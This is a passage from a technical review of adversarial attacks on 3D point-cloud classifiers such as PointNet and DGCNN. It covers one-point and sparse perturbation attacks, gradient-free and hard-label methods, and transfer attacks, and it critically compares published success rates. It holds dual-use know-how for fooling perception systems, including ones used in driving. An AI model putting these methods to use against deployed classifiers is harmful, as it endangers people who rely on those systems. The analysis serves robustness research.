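The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the input as t goes from 0 to 1. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole output. With many inputs, the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides this whole difference in score among the points.

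The formula does not specify a baseline, and Tan and Kotthaus do not name theirs. A natural choice would be to put every point at the centre, so the path enlarges the object from a single dot to its full size. In the basic PointNet, a point that supplies no maximum to the max pooling at full size has a plain gradient of zero. It may supply several maxima when the object is smaller, and integrated gradients would give it credit for those. With this baseline, the factor in front of the integral would also give more weight to points far from the centre.

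The One Point Attack selects the point with the largest contribution and sets the gradient of every other point to zero, so that only the selected point moves. It then uses Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, to lower the score of the class the network originally predicted. The attack succeeds when another class has the highest score. An optional penalty limits how far the point moves, but it was not used in the main experiments.

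The search often gets stuck, so Tan and Kotthaus check its progress every 25 steps. If the average score of the original class has gone up since the last check, they add random noise to the chosen point's position. They give up on an object when the attack reaches its maximum number of steps, or when the score has stopped falling and hardly varies even with the noise.

The idea of moving a single point came from a failed experiment. Tan and Kotthaus had tried to generate the network's ideal example of a class by changing a whole cloud to maximise the class score. With images, this technique can produce recognisable patterns. With PointNet, the optimiser pushed a few points farther and farther out and left the rest mostly unchanged, whether it started from an actual car, an average of the test objects or a cloud with all coordinates at zero. Nearly all the positive contributions then came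 from those few points. If moving a few points outward is the fastest way to raise a score, moving one point could plausibly lower a score too.

The attack only lowers the original class's score and doesn't control which class replaces it, so the wrong answers were unevenly distributed. Almost all the doors were classified as curtains, and "radio" was the most common wrong answer overall. For targeted attacks, Tan and Kotthaus also raise the target class's score, which is much harder to do with a single point.

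The Critical Traversal Attack does not fix the number of points in advance. It first moves the highest-ranked point until the class changes or progress stops. If this fails, it adds the next point in the ranking and tries again with both, and so on through all the points with positive contributions. It uses no noise, partly because one point was usually enough with noise, so the two attacks would have given nearly the same results.

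This search finds the smallest number of points that works when points are added in the order of one ranking. It tries the top point, then the top two, then the top three, but never just the first and fifth. In the printed pseudocode, points also keep their displacements from failed attempts, so a useless point still counts toward the total. The attack might therefore move five points when a different pair would have been enough.

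Tan and Kotthaus report an average of 2 points for PointNet in one table and 6 in another, with identical success rates and distances. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper supports 6 for the attack without a distance penalty. It reports that adding a small penalty greatly reduced the average to 3.04, so the average without the penalty must have been higher.

### Looking for points that work together

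None of these attacks directly tests whether the selected points help or hinder one another. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tries to build such a test into the selection with an attack called SCP, for sparse and cooperative perturbation.

SCP first ranks the points by the length of their gradients and keeps the top 256. It then builds a set one point at a time, using second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as points move. For a set of t points, these form a 3t × 3t table called the Hessian. Tang and colleagues accept a new point only if the enlarged set's Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, like the inside of a bowl.

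They don't need to examine the whole table each time. Let A be the Hessian of the points already chosen, C the 3 × 3 block of the candidate and B the block that links the candidate to the others. If A is positive definite, then the enlarged table

$$H'=\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\ B^\top&C\end{bmatrix}$$

is positive definite exactly when the Schur complement, C − BᵀA⁻¹B, is positive definite too. That is only a 3 × 3 matrix, however large the set has become. The attack computes its smallest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the least curved direction, and accepts the candidate if this value is above zero. A later pass lowers the bar to −0.000001 to allow for rounding errors and borderline cases.

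SCP moves the selected points by minimising a misclassification loss plus a distortion penalty, following the dense attack of Xiang's team. It runs 500 gradient steps in each of ten rounds and adjusts the penalty's weight between rounds. That makes 5,000 steps per object, compared with 250 in Kim's attack.

The reasoning behind the selection contains a sign error. Tang and colleagues call a set of moves Δ₁, …, Δ_t cooperative if

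$$L\Big(P+\sum_i\alpha_i\Delta_i\Big)>\sum_i\alpha_i L(P+\Delta_i)$$

where the positive weights α_i add up to 1. They then state that a bowl-shaped loss guarantees this. Jensen's inequality, the standard result about such functions, gives the opposite: in a bowl, the loss at a weighted average of several positions is lower than the weighted average of their losses. The sign should be "<".

The corrected inequality also fits the attack better. Tang's attack minimises L, so a lower value means the network is closer to a wrong answer. Moves that work well together should therefore give a lower loss than the average of the separate moves, but the printed inequality describes a combination with a higher loss.

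This correction need not affect the selection procedure, which tests for a bowl-shaped loss and never uses the printed inequality. But it makes one of the supporting results harder to defend. Tang and colleagues counted pairs of points on PointNet, labelling a pair cooperative if it satisfied the inequality with ">" and counteractive if it satisfied it with "<". They found many more cooperative pairs. If L is the loss that the attack minimises, the labels are the wrong way round and most of the counted pairs do worse in combination. If they plotted a loss that the attacker wants to raise, the labels are right, but the procedure should not be looking for a bowl-shaped loss.

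Even with the right sign, the test doesn't measure cooperation in the ordinary sense, where two moves together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. A small example shows why. Suppose one point moves a distance u and another a distance v, and the loss is

$$L(u,v)=1-u-v+\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12v^2+c\,uv$$

The number c describes the interaction between the two points. Moving either point alone by a distance of 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.5, so the separate gains add up to 1.

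| Interaction c | Schur complement, 1 − c² | Loss after half of each move | Gain from both full moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (points interfere) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 (points help each other) | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.5 |

All three pairs pass the Schur test. They also satisfy the corrected inequality, because the loss after half of each move is below 0.5. But in the first row, the second point adds nothing to what the first achieves alone. The test gives the interfering pair and the helpful pair the same score because it squares the interaction. The pair that doesn't interact gets the highest score.

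The loss that Tang and colleagues give as a suitable example, negative cross-entropy, is also a problem. It is the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The basic PointNet, without its alignment networks, consists of linear layers, units that replace negative values with zero, and max pooling. Its class scores change linearly under small moves that don't switch a unit on or off or change which point supplies a maximum. The logarithm of a class probability curves downwards as the scores change, so this loss never curves upwards and no set of points could pass the strict test. In the full PointNet, the alignment networks multiply coordinates by numbers that themselves depend on the cloud, which can add upward curvature. The lower bar may also matter, because a candidate with no curvature scores zero and is accepted.

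In practice the attack works very well. Tang and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate on all four networks they tried, with an average of 34 moved points on PointNet. They also checked whether building the set one point at a time gives worse results than computing the full Hessian and analysing it directly:

| Network | Full Hessian | One point at a time | Average points moved, full / one at a time |
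|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.9 s | 11.7 s | 34 / 34 |
| DGCNN | 198.0 s | 24.3 s | 63 / 62 |
| Point Transformer | 349.2 s | 43.5 s | 52 / 52 |
| Mamba3D | 285.3 s | 37.1 s | 49 / 49 |

The shortcut is seven and a half to eight times faster than the full Hessian method, without lowering the success rate or needing more points. This confirms that it is a good approximation, but both methods look for the same bowl shape, so comparing them doesn't show whether that shape helps. Testing this would require comparing SCP with an attack that takes the 34 points with the longest gradients and moves them with the same 5,000 steps. The team's ablations, which vary one part of the attack at a time, do not include this comparison. SCP's success may therefore owe more to the thorough optimisation than to the choice of points.

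### How much does the choice of points matter?

The simplest control is to move points at random. Zhao and colleagues did this on PointNet with ModelNet40, scaling the random moves to be about as large overall as those of the nudge attack. With one point, random moves changed 12 per cent of the answers and the nudge attack changed 25 per cent. With ten, the figures were 18 and 62 per cent, even though the random moves were larger in total. The gradients clearly help, but because both the points and the directions were random, the control doesn't show whether they help in choosing the points, the directions or both.

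Kim's team came closer to isolating the effect of the choice by borrowing selection rules from attacks that delete points and moving the selected points instead. Choosing points at random fooled PointNet on 56 per cent of objects and took 413 points on average. Choosing the points with the largest gradients did little better, fooling it on 58 per cent with 424 points. Kim's own attack fooled it on 89 per cent with 36 points, but part of this reduction in points comes from moving them farther. The Hausdorff distance was about 0.019 for Kim's attack and 0.0025 for the borrowed rules, so the farthest-moved points in Kim's attack went roughly seven times as far.

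In the cleanest comparison, Tan and Kotthaus kept the One Point Attack's moving procedure and changed only how it ranks the points. The attack succeeded on 98.7 per cent of objects with integrated gradients, 82.5 per cent with plain gradients, and 83.4 per cent with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The points moved about equally far in all three cases, so the higher success rate is strong evidence that integrated gradients find better points.

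The random noise made a bigger difference. Tan and Kotthaus found that without it, the success rate of the One Point Attack fell to 56.1 per cent, even with the better ranking. They suggest that the noise moves the search out of places where the gradient gives no useful direction. Max pooling creates many such places. Moderate noise also shortened the moves, while heavy noise effectively restarted the search from somewhere else.

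Comparing the two teams' results supports the same conclusion. Zhao's one-point attack succeeded on 25 per cent of objects, while Tan and Kotthaus reached 82.5 per cent with plain gradients on the same collection and against the same type of network. The ranking rules aren't identical, and Tan and Kotthaus counted only objects that the network had classified correctly. But both attacks choose their point by its gradient, so most of the gap probably comes from how they move it. Zhao's point takes fixed steps of 0.5 along each axis, half the radius of the object, and can easily jump over a position that would have worked. Tan and Kotthaus use Adam, which can make finer adjustments, and add noise, which gives the search further chances.

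Being free to move a point anywhere also matters. Tan and Kotthaus used the One Point Attack to change one pixel in the input to a handwritten-digit classifier. The attack succeeded on 1.2 per cent of images when the pixel had to stay within the normal range of greys, and on 51.7 per cent when it could take any value.

Because of max pooling, which point an attack moves may matter less than it seems. Removing a point from its old position usually changes PointNet's summary very little, and the point's features at its new position depend only on that position. Two attacks that move different points to the same spot should therefore have similar effects.

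For long moves on PointNet, the choice of point mostly sets where the search begins. A good ranking helps because it starts the search somewhere with a useful gradient, but noise can partly make up for a bad start. A randomly chosen point, moved with the same procedure and enough noise, might therefore do nearly as well as the top-ranked one, though neither team tested this. In the short-move attacks by Kim's and Tang's teams, by contrast, the points stay close to the surface. Each can reach only a small region around its starting position, so the choice of points determines what the attack can achieve.

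## What can an attacker do without the gradients?

An attacker who can't read a network's weights can still submit point clouds and see the outputs. If the outputs include class probabilities, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the predicted class stays the same. The second nudge attack by Zhao and colleagues uses these probabilities to guide differential evolution, a trial-and-selection method that needs no gradients. The attack follows the one-pixel attack on images by Su, Vargas and Sakurai.

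### Differential evolution

The attack keeps a pool of candidates, each a list of numbers that describes one possible change to the cloud. The first pool is random. In every round, the attack builds a challenger for each candidate a_j. It begins with mutation, which takes the best candidate so far and adds a scaled difference between two others picked at random:

$$t = a_{best} + m\,(a_{r_1}-a_{r_2})$$

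The factor m sets the strength of the mutation. Crossover then builds the challenger by taking each number at random from either t or a_j. The attack applies the challenger to the cloud and submits the altered cloud to the network. If the challenger scores better than a_j, it replaces a_j in the next pool. In an untargeted attack, a better score presumably means a lower probability for the correct class.

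Suppose the object is a chair, each candidate gives a new position for one point, and m is 0.5:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| First random candidate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second random candidate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mutant t | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Current candidate a_j | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Challenger, with x and z from t | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

If the network gives "chair" a probability of 0.65 with a_j and 0.40 with the challenger, the challenger replaces a_j. Early on, the candidates are scattered, so the differences between them produce large mutations and the search covers a lot of space. As the candidates gather around good positions, the mutations shrink and the search becomes finer.

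A candidate must also identify which point to move. In the one-pixel attack, five numbers describe a change, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. A point would need four, an index and three coordinates. The pseudocode from Zhao's team gives each candidate only one number for each point in the budget, though the team presumably used more. Mutating an index also makes little sense in an unordered list, since point 400 may be nowhere near point 401. This probably does little harm on PointNet, where the point's new position matters most.

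Zhao and colleagues used a pool of 100 candidates and ten rounds, so the attack tests about 1,000 new candidates per object after the first 100. That is about as many runs as the one-point gradient attack needs. Larger pools made the attack more successful, while extra rounds added little.

### Why trial and error can beat the gradient

Differential evolution doesn't use gradients, yet by moving one point it fooled PointNet on 33 per cent of ModelNet40 objects, compared with 25 per cent for the gradient version. The gap was larger on DGCNN. Zhao's team point out that differential evolution tends to avoid local optima, positions where every small move makes the attack worse although a better position exists farther away. It tests positions all over the space and can jump from one region to another.

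The gradient has a further limitation on DGCNN, because the network's links between neighbouring points change abruptly when a point moves. The gradient is calculated with the current links held fixed, so it leaves out the effect of changing them. A method that submits the altered cloud and reads the output probabilities includes that effect. This might explain why the lead is larger on DGCNN, though Zhao and colleagues don't test it.

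The comparison also somewhat overstates the advantage of differential evolution. The team tuned the gradient attack on PointNet, so its settings may suit DGCNN badly. Differential evolution keeps the best candidate it finds, while the gradient algorithm as printed returns the point's final position, even if an earlier one was better. The team also report no distances for differential evolution, so it may have won partly by moving points farther. A better gradient search, such as the One Point Attack, succeeds far more often than 25 per cent of the time.

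It is unclear how much the evolution itself contributes, because the first 100 candidates are random and the search settles after a few rounds. The team's random control made only one attempt per object. A simple further control would test 1,100 random moves and keep the best.

The gradient-free version loses this advantage when the attack can move many points. With 150 points, the gradient version did better on PointNet. A 150-point candidate has 450 coordinates, compared with three for a one-point candidate, and 1,000 trials cover very little of that space. A single gradient computation gives a direction for all 450 coordinates.

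### When the network returns only a label

Zhao's team call this variant "decision-based", a name that seems to come from their paper's background section, where they use it for any attack that queries the network without gradients. Their two examples are the one-pixel attack, which needs class probabilities, and the boundary attack that Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, which needs only the predicted class. The term "black-box" is ambiguous in the same way, because Naderi and Bajić define it as access to the model's input and output, and the output could be class probabilities or only the predicted class.

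In practice, it matters a lot whether the attacker sees the classifier's scores or only its predicted label. If a change lowers the probability of "chair" from 0.95 to 0.55, a score-based attacker knows to continue in that direction, while a hard-label attacker sees "chair" both times. With only labels, differential evolution would guess at random until a candidate succeeded, because all the unsuccessful candidates would rank equally.

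Hard-label attacks avoid this by starting from a cloud that the network already misclassifies and bringing it closer to the original. *3DHacker* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach from images to point clouds. It begins by blending the original object with objects of other classes. To do this, it links each point to its ten nearest neighbours and uses the resulting graph to split the shape into low frequencies, which carry the overall form, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. It blends these frequencies rather than the coordinates because points in different objects don't naturally correspond, so averaging their positions would ruin the shape. The initial blend takes 85 per cent of the low frequencies and 20 per cent of the high frequencies from the original object. If the label doesn't change, the attack lowers the original's share until it does.

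The attack then looks for the decision boundary, the surface that separates clouds the classifier labels correctly from those it mislabels. It queries the classifier with the cloud halfway between the blend and the original. The returned label shows which half of the interval contains the boundary, and the attack repeats the step on that half. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.

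The next step is to find a direction that leads away from the correct class. The attack adds B small random displacements v_i to the boundary cloud P_b, one at a time, and submits each result:

$$\nabla S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\varphi(P_b+v_i)\,v_i$$

Here φ is 1 if a displacement keeps the label wrong and −1 if it doesn't, so the average of the displacements weighted by φ points roughly towards the side of the boundary where the label is wrong. The attack takes a step in that direction, then moves back towards the original cloud until it meets the boundary again, ideally closer to the original than before. Repeating this moves the cloud along the boundary. When it gets stuck, the attack makes the same kind of move in the cloud's frequencies instead of its coordinates.

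*3DHacker* tests 50 displacements in each of 200 rounds, or 10,000 queries before counting the searches for the boundary. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this number in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*. Their successor to *3DHacker* searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original cloud to the current boundary cloud. Every other position on the semicircle is closer to the original than the boundary cloud is, so any cloud there that still gets the wrong label is an improvement. At 30 degrees from the diameter, for example, the distance to the original is 13 per cent shorter.

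Liu's team report that their attack needed an average of 2,405 queries on PointNet, 2,800 on PointNet++ and 2,660 on DGCNN. It needed 13,392 on PointNet when it used the older search instead. The attack succeeded 82.4 per cent of the time with a limit of 500 queries, and 100 per cent of the time with a limit of 2,000.

The lower query counts don't fit the settings in the same paper. The semicircle search also needs an estimated direction, for which the team say they use 30√t queries in round t, or about 20,000 over the stated 100 rounds. A total of 2,405 queries would cover only about 23 rounds, with almost none left for the search along the semicircle. The attack may stop early on most objects, or the team may have estimated the direction less often than the text suggests. Until someone reproduces the count, it is safer to say that these attacks need from a few thousand to well over ten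 thousand queries.

Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that fewer queries make an attack harder for commercial recognition services to notice, since these services often limit how fast a customer can submit requests. They also say that a security test for driving systems must finish within milliseconds, but their attack takes 2.42 seconds per object on PointNet.

### Is there a hard-label attack that moves only a few points?

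Neither of these attacks limits how many points it moves. The blend changes every point, and so does each random displacement. Both teams wanted changes that people and outlier filters would miss, which favours many small shifts over a few large ones. Liu's team reject any starting cloud with a point more than 0.2 from the original object, a rule that a one-point attack would usually break.

Both papers also describe the shifting attack by Xiang's team as modifying a few points, although it shifts nearly the whole cloud. Their use of "few" is therefore a poor guide to how many points an attack moves.

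A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no hard-label attack with a small point budget. The newer attacks that restrict which points move, such as SCP by Tang and colleagues, still need gradients. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) presents an attack that splits the cloud at random into K subsets, takes a trial gradient step on every combination of them, and moves only the combination with the best trade-off between misleading the network and distorting the shape. Eight subsets would give 255 combinations, the smallest of which would contain 128 points. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) assumes an attacker with little access to the target's parameters or outputs, but its attack generates a whole altered cloud, and its stated goal doesn't include a point budget.

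The gap probably reflects what researchers have chosen to study more than any real obstacle. The random control by Zhao's team is already a crude hard-label attack. It moves one point without using any information about the network, and sometimes changes PointNet's answer. An attacker who could check the label after each attempt could try again whenever a move failed, and would do at least as well.

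A more careful attacker could move 150 points far enough to change the label and then put them back one at a time, leaving a point in its original place whenever the label stayed wrong. One pass would take 150 queries and would usually leave fewer points moved. It might not find the smallest possible set, because the result depends on the order in which the attacker restores the points. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works on point clouds.

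### Using another network as a stand-in

A transfer attack needs no answers from the target at all, because the attacker computes it on another network. Zhao and colleagues tried this with ModelNet40 clouds made on PointNet. They tested them on DGCNN and on a second PointNet trained from different starting weights, and set the results beside those of two attacks by Xiang's team that add points:

| Attack made on PointNet | Points edited | Success on DGCNN | Success on retrained PointNet |
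|---|---|---|---|
| One-point nudge | 1 | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| 150-point nudge | 150 | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Added clusters (Xiang's team) | 768 | 16.9% | 48.3% |
| Added objects (Xiang's team) | 192 | 16.5% | 39.2% |

Zhao's team conclude that nudge attacks transfer better than the earlier ones. On DGCNN, moving one point worked about twice as well as adding hundreds. Clouds from Xiang's team fooled the retrained PointNet much more often than they fooled DGCNN, as expected, because two copies of the same design should share more weaknesses than two different designs. The nudged clouds, however, fooled DGCNN more often than they fooled the retrained PointNet.

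The one-point nudges computed on PointNet fooled DGCNN on 33.5 per cent of objects, compared with 25.0 per cent for PointNet itself. If each test used 256 clouds, the team's usual number, the margin of error on these percentages is five or six percentage points, so chance could explain some of that gap, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 33.5 and 19.9. A one-point attack computed with DGCNN's own gradients succeeded on 36.5 per cent, only three percentage points more than the attack computed on PointNet.

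A plausible explanation is that DGCNN is sensitive to stray points, whichever network the attacker used to place them. The team ran their random control only on PointNet. If moving one point at random also changed about 30 per cent of DGCNN's answers, almost none of the 33.5 per cent would be due to the attack's use of PointNet. The same problem affects the retrained PointNet to a lesser degree. Its figure was 19.9 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for random moves on the original PointNet, so transfer may account for about eight percentage points.

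The evidence for transfer is stronger with 150 points. Random moves of about the same overall size changed 18 per cent of PointNet's answers, while the transferred moves changed 52.2 per cent of the retrained network's. That is still far below the 97 per cent the attack achieved on the network it was made for.

By contrast, Tan and Kotthaus found that PointNet++, DGCNN and PointMLP all largely resisted one-point adversarial clouds made using PointNet. They suggest that grouping neighbours protects these networks, but this can't fully explain the difference, because DGCNN also groups neighbours in the experiment by Zhao's team.

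Two differences between the attacks might explain the conflict, and the first is when they stop. The One Point Attack stops as soon as PointNet's answer changes, so the cloud ends up just past PointNet's decision boundary. Another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so a cloud that barely fools PointNet may not fool the other network. The nudge algorithm, as printed, runs for all 500 steps even if it has already succeeded, and can move the cloud well past the boundary.

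The other difference is distance. The nudged point moved 1.68 units on average, while Tan and Kotthaus's point ended up about 0.86 from the object. When Tan and Kotthaus attacked DGCNN directly, they needed an average of 1.69. The nudges may therefore have fooled DGCNN because they moved the point about as far as a direct attack needs to. The measures differ slightly, though, because the 1.68 is the distance from the point's old position and the other two figures are distances from the nearest original point. A point that crosses from one side of a chair to the other can travel a long way and still end up close to the chair.

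Distance could also explain Tan and Kotthaus's other transfer results. PointNet++ resisted clouds made on DGCNN and PointMLP, but those two networks did not resist clouds made on PointNet++. Tan and Kotthaus attribute this to PointNet++'s random sampling and its grouping of points at several scales. But fooling PointNet++ took a point about 16 units from the object, compared with less than 2 for the other networks. A point that far out is likely to disturb almost any classifier, while a point 2 units out may be too close to disturb PointNet++. Separating the effect of distance from that of shared weaknesses would require moving randomly chosen points equally far in random directions and counting how often each network's answer changes.

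## How many points does it take to fool a benchmark classifier?

An attacker who can move a point anywhere can fool PointNet on almost every object by moving one. If the points have to stay close to the surface, an attack that always succeeds needs to move about 30. Published success rates for single-point attacks range from 12 to 99 per cent, depending on the attack, network and dataset.

The table lists results for untargeted attacks on clouds of 1,024 points. The nudge and random results come from Zhao and colleagues, the One Point and Critical Traversal results from Tan and Kotthaus, and the SCP results from Tang and colleagues. In the last three rows, the attack determined how many points to move on each object, and the number in brackets is the average. Among the networks tested, SpiderCNN extends the filters of image networks to point sets, and PointASNL adjusts its sampled points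 to cope with outliers and noise.

| Points | Attack | Access | Dataset | PointNet, % | DGCNN, % | Other networks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random move | none | ModelNet40 | 12.0 | | |
| 1 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet10 | 12.3 | 35.4 | |
| 1 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet40 | 25.0 | 36.5 | |
| 1 | Nudge, evolution | score-based | ModelNet10 | 20.8 | 80.2 | |
| 1 | Nudge, evolution | score-based | ModelNet40 | 32.7 | 66.3 | |
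| 1 | One Point Attack | white-box | ModelNet40 | 98.7 | 90.9 | PointNet++ 99.1, PointMLP 52.9 |
| 2 | SCP | white-box | ModelNet40 | 87.8 | | |
| 5 | SCP | white-box | ModelNet40 | 98.0 | | |
| 10 | Random move | none | ModelNet40 | 18.0 | | |
| 10 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet10 | 37.7 | 92.3 | |
| 10 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet40 | 61.7 | 90.0 | |
| 10 | Nudge, evolution | score-based | ModelNet10 | 38.6 | 95.0 | |
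| 10 | Nudge, evolution | score-based | ModelNet40 | 63.4 | 87.1 | |
| 10 | SCP | white-box | ModelNet40 | 98.7 | | |
| 20 | SCP | white-box | ModelNet40 | 99.2 | | |
| 100 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet40 | 93.8 | | |
| 150 | Random move | none | ModelNet40 | 18.3 | | |
| 150 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet10 | 82.3 | 95.8 | |
| 150 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet40 | 97.4 | 97.3 | |
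| 150 | Nudge, evolution | score-based | ModelNet10 | 67.3 | 100 | |
| 150 | Nudge, evolution | score-based | ModelNet40 | 89.1 | 97.0 | |
| 200 | Nudge, gradient | white-box | ModelNet40 | 98.2 | | |
| varies | Critical Traversal | white-box | ModelNet40 | 100 (2 or 6) | 100 (3) | PointNet++ 99.5 (6), PointMLP 99.8 (13) |
| varies | Kim and colleagues | white-box | ModelNet40 | 89.4 (36) | 62.2 (107) | PointNet++ 88.8 (59), SpiderCNN 89.9 (57), PointASNL 72.2 (45) |
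| varies | SCP | white-box | ModelNet40 | 100 (34) | 100 (62) | Point Transformer 100 (52), Mamba3D 100 (49) |

The entry is "2 or 6" because Tan and Kotthaus print both averages for the same attack. Their earlier supplement supports 6, but a targeted version of the attack, aimed at the class the network ranked second, needed only 5 points. Every such success would also count as an untargeted one, so 6 looks a little high. The tables contain at least one other copying error, since the digits of the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances for the One Point Attack are transposed between two of them.

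The attacks work on real scans as well as clean CAD models. On the scans in ScanObjectNN, Kim's team fooled PointNet on 91.7 per cent of objects with 34 points, and SCP fooled it on 89.3 per cent with two. The One Point Attack succeeded on 95.1 per cent of objects from ShapeNet, another collection of CAD models.

### The range from 12 to 80 per cent

The abstract of the nudge paper gives a success rate of 12–80 per cent for moving one point and 37–95 per cent for moving ten. Both ranges cover only untargeted attacks, and all four figures come from ModelNet10. The low figures are for the gradient version on PointNet, and the high ones are for differential evolution on DGCNN. An attacker who moves one point to fool PointNet on ModelNet10 can expect to succeed 12 or 21 per cent of the time, depending on the version.

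The high figures also come from a small sample. Zhao and colleagues say they usually used 256 clouds, but all twelve of their untargeted success rates for differential evolution are fractions of 101, cut off after two decimals. For example, 80.19 per cent is 81 out of 101, and 95.04 per cent is 96 out of 101. They apparently tested this version on only 101 clouds, which gives the 80 per cent figure a margin of error of about eight percentage points. On PointNet with ModelNet40, differential evolution succeeded 33 per cent of the time and the gradient version 25 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In one-point attacks on DGCNN, differential evolution led by 30 and 45 percentage points, which is too much to be due to chance.

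Even the weaker one-point results compare well with older attacks that changed far more points. Moving one point with the gradient version reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 68.0 per cent. The two attacks by Yang and colleagues reduced it to 75.1 per cent by adding 100 points and to 67.6 per cent by removing 200.

### How much do random moves achieve?

Some of these attacks would succeed without any information about the network. On ModelNet40, moving one point at random changed 12 per cent of PointNet's answers, while the gradient attack changed 25 per cent.

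The success rates understate the difference, because Zhao's team count any changed answer as a success, including a change from one wrong class to another. Accuracy gives a better idea of the damage. PointNet classified 89.2 per cent of the test objects correctly before any attack:

| Points moved | Accuracy after random moves | Accuracy after nudge attack | Loss from random moves | Loss from nudge attack |
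|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 68.0% | 7 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 78% | 33.5% | 11 points | 56 points |
| 150 | 79% | 0.4% | 10 points | 89 points |

So with one point, the nudge attack did about three times as much damage as a random move, not twice as much. (The losses are approximate, since PointNet's accuracy on the sampled clouds may have differed slightly from its accuracy on the whole test set.)

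Randomly moving 150 points did no more harm than moving ten. The team scaled the random moves by their combined size, so each of the 150 points moved less than half as far as each of the ten.

The random-move control was tested on only one network and one dataset, ModelNet40, so the lowest figure in the abstract, the gradient version's 12.3 per cent on ModelNet10, has no proper comparison. It is almost the same as the 12.0 per cent for random moves on ModelNet40. Random moves probably change fewer answers on ModelNet10, which has only nine wrong classes, but without a measurement it is unclear whether the gradient helped there at all.

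### Why do the studies disagree?

The widest gap in success rate is between two white-box attacks that each move one point to fool PointNet on ModelNet40. One succeeds on 25 per cent of objects and the other on 98.7 per cent.

Different definitions of success explain very little of this. Tan and Kotthaus attacked only objects that the network had classified correctly, while Zhao's team also attacked misclassified ones. The nudge attack changed the classification from right to wrong for at least 21 per cent of all clouds, based on the accuracy figures, and at most 25 per cent, based on the success rate. That is between 24 and 28 per cent of the correctly classified clouds.

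The choice of objects may matter slightly more. Tan and Kotthaus drew 25 test objects from each class, so a class with few test objects counted as much as a common one. If some shapes are much easier to attack than others, the equal weighting would change the average, but it could hardly quadruple it.

Neither attack limited how far points could move, so displacement limits can't explain the gap either. The remaining explanation is the search itself, since the One Point Attack benefits from added noise and finer steps. Zhao's team may also have tuned over too narrow a range. For one point, they chose a step size of 0.5, the largest of the nine they tried, so the best value may be larger.

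Displacement matters much more when comparing the One Point Attack with attacks that need dozens of points. Kim's attack penalizes distance, so it spreads the change over 36 points near the surface, while the One Point Attack moves a single point, usually far from the object.

Among attacks that keep points close, the quality of the search matters again. SCP fooled PointNet on 98.7 per cent of objects with ten points, while Kim's attack used 36 points and succeeded on 89.4 per cent. Their largest displacements were about the same, although the two teams may have scaled their objects differently, so the distances are only roughly comparable. SCP takes 20 times as many gradient steps per object, which probably explains much of its advantage.

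The same attack can give different results in different papers. Kim's team reported that their attack fooled DGCNN on 62.2 per cent of ModelNet40 objects with 107 points. Tang and colleagues reported 73.6 per cent with 138 points for the same attack, network and dataset. A difference of ten percentage points between two papers may therefore come only from implementation and settings.

A low success rate is weak evidence that a network is robust. In Tang's experiments, Kim's attack moved 207 points and fooled Point Transformer on only 54.7 per cent of objects, while SCP fooled the same network on every object by moving 52. A high success rate is more informative because it shows that a successful change exists for most objects.

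### Is DGCNN easier or harder to fool than PointNet?

Zhao and colleagues found DGCNN more fragile than PointNet. Their attack succeeded more often on DGCNN in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered both versions of the attack, three point budgets, two datasets, and targeted and untargeted settings. Kim and colleagues, however, called DGCNN the most robust of the five networks they tested. Fooling it took the most points on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, although on ScanObjectNN their attack succeeded less often on PointASNL (55.9 per cent) than on DGCNN (66.5 per cent).

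Tuning doesn't explain the nudge result, because Zhao's team chose their settings on PointNet, which should have made PointNet look more fragile, yet DGCNN was still the more fragile of the two. Tuning could explain part of Kim's result, because PointNet was also that team's main test network. SCP fooled DGCNN on every object, so Kim's failures on DGCNN were failures of the attack. SCP still needed 62 points on DGCNN and only 34 on PointNet, so both teams that kept their points close to the surface found that DGCNN takes more points to fool.

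This makes displacement a likely explanation. If a point shifts slightly, the offsets DGCNN computes to its neighbours still describe nearly the same surface, but if it moves far away, all its offsets become large, and max pooling can carry the resulting extreme values into the summary of the whole cloud. DGCNN could therefore be more robust to many small moves and less robust to one large move.

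The One Point Attack's results don't fit this explanation. The attack also lets the point move anywhere, but it fooled PointNet on 98.7 per cent of objects and DGCNN on 90.9 per cent, so DGCNN was slightly harder to fool even with unlimited distance. Tan and Kotthaus had tuned their step size for PointNet, so the true gap may be smaller, but their results give no evidence that DGCNN is much weaker.

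The two results may differ because one search was more thorough than the other. A thorough search shows whether one point can change the answer from any position, while a weak search depends more on how common such positions are. If DGCNN gives wrong answers with the point almost anywhere away from the object, a weak search will often succeed. PointNet might have a suitable position for nearly every object, but in a smaller region that only a thorough search finds reliably. The results for differential evolution fit this explanation, since it tries positions all over the space and was twice as successful on DGCNN as on PointNet with ModelNet40.

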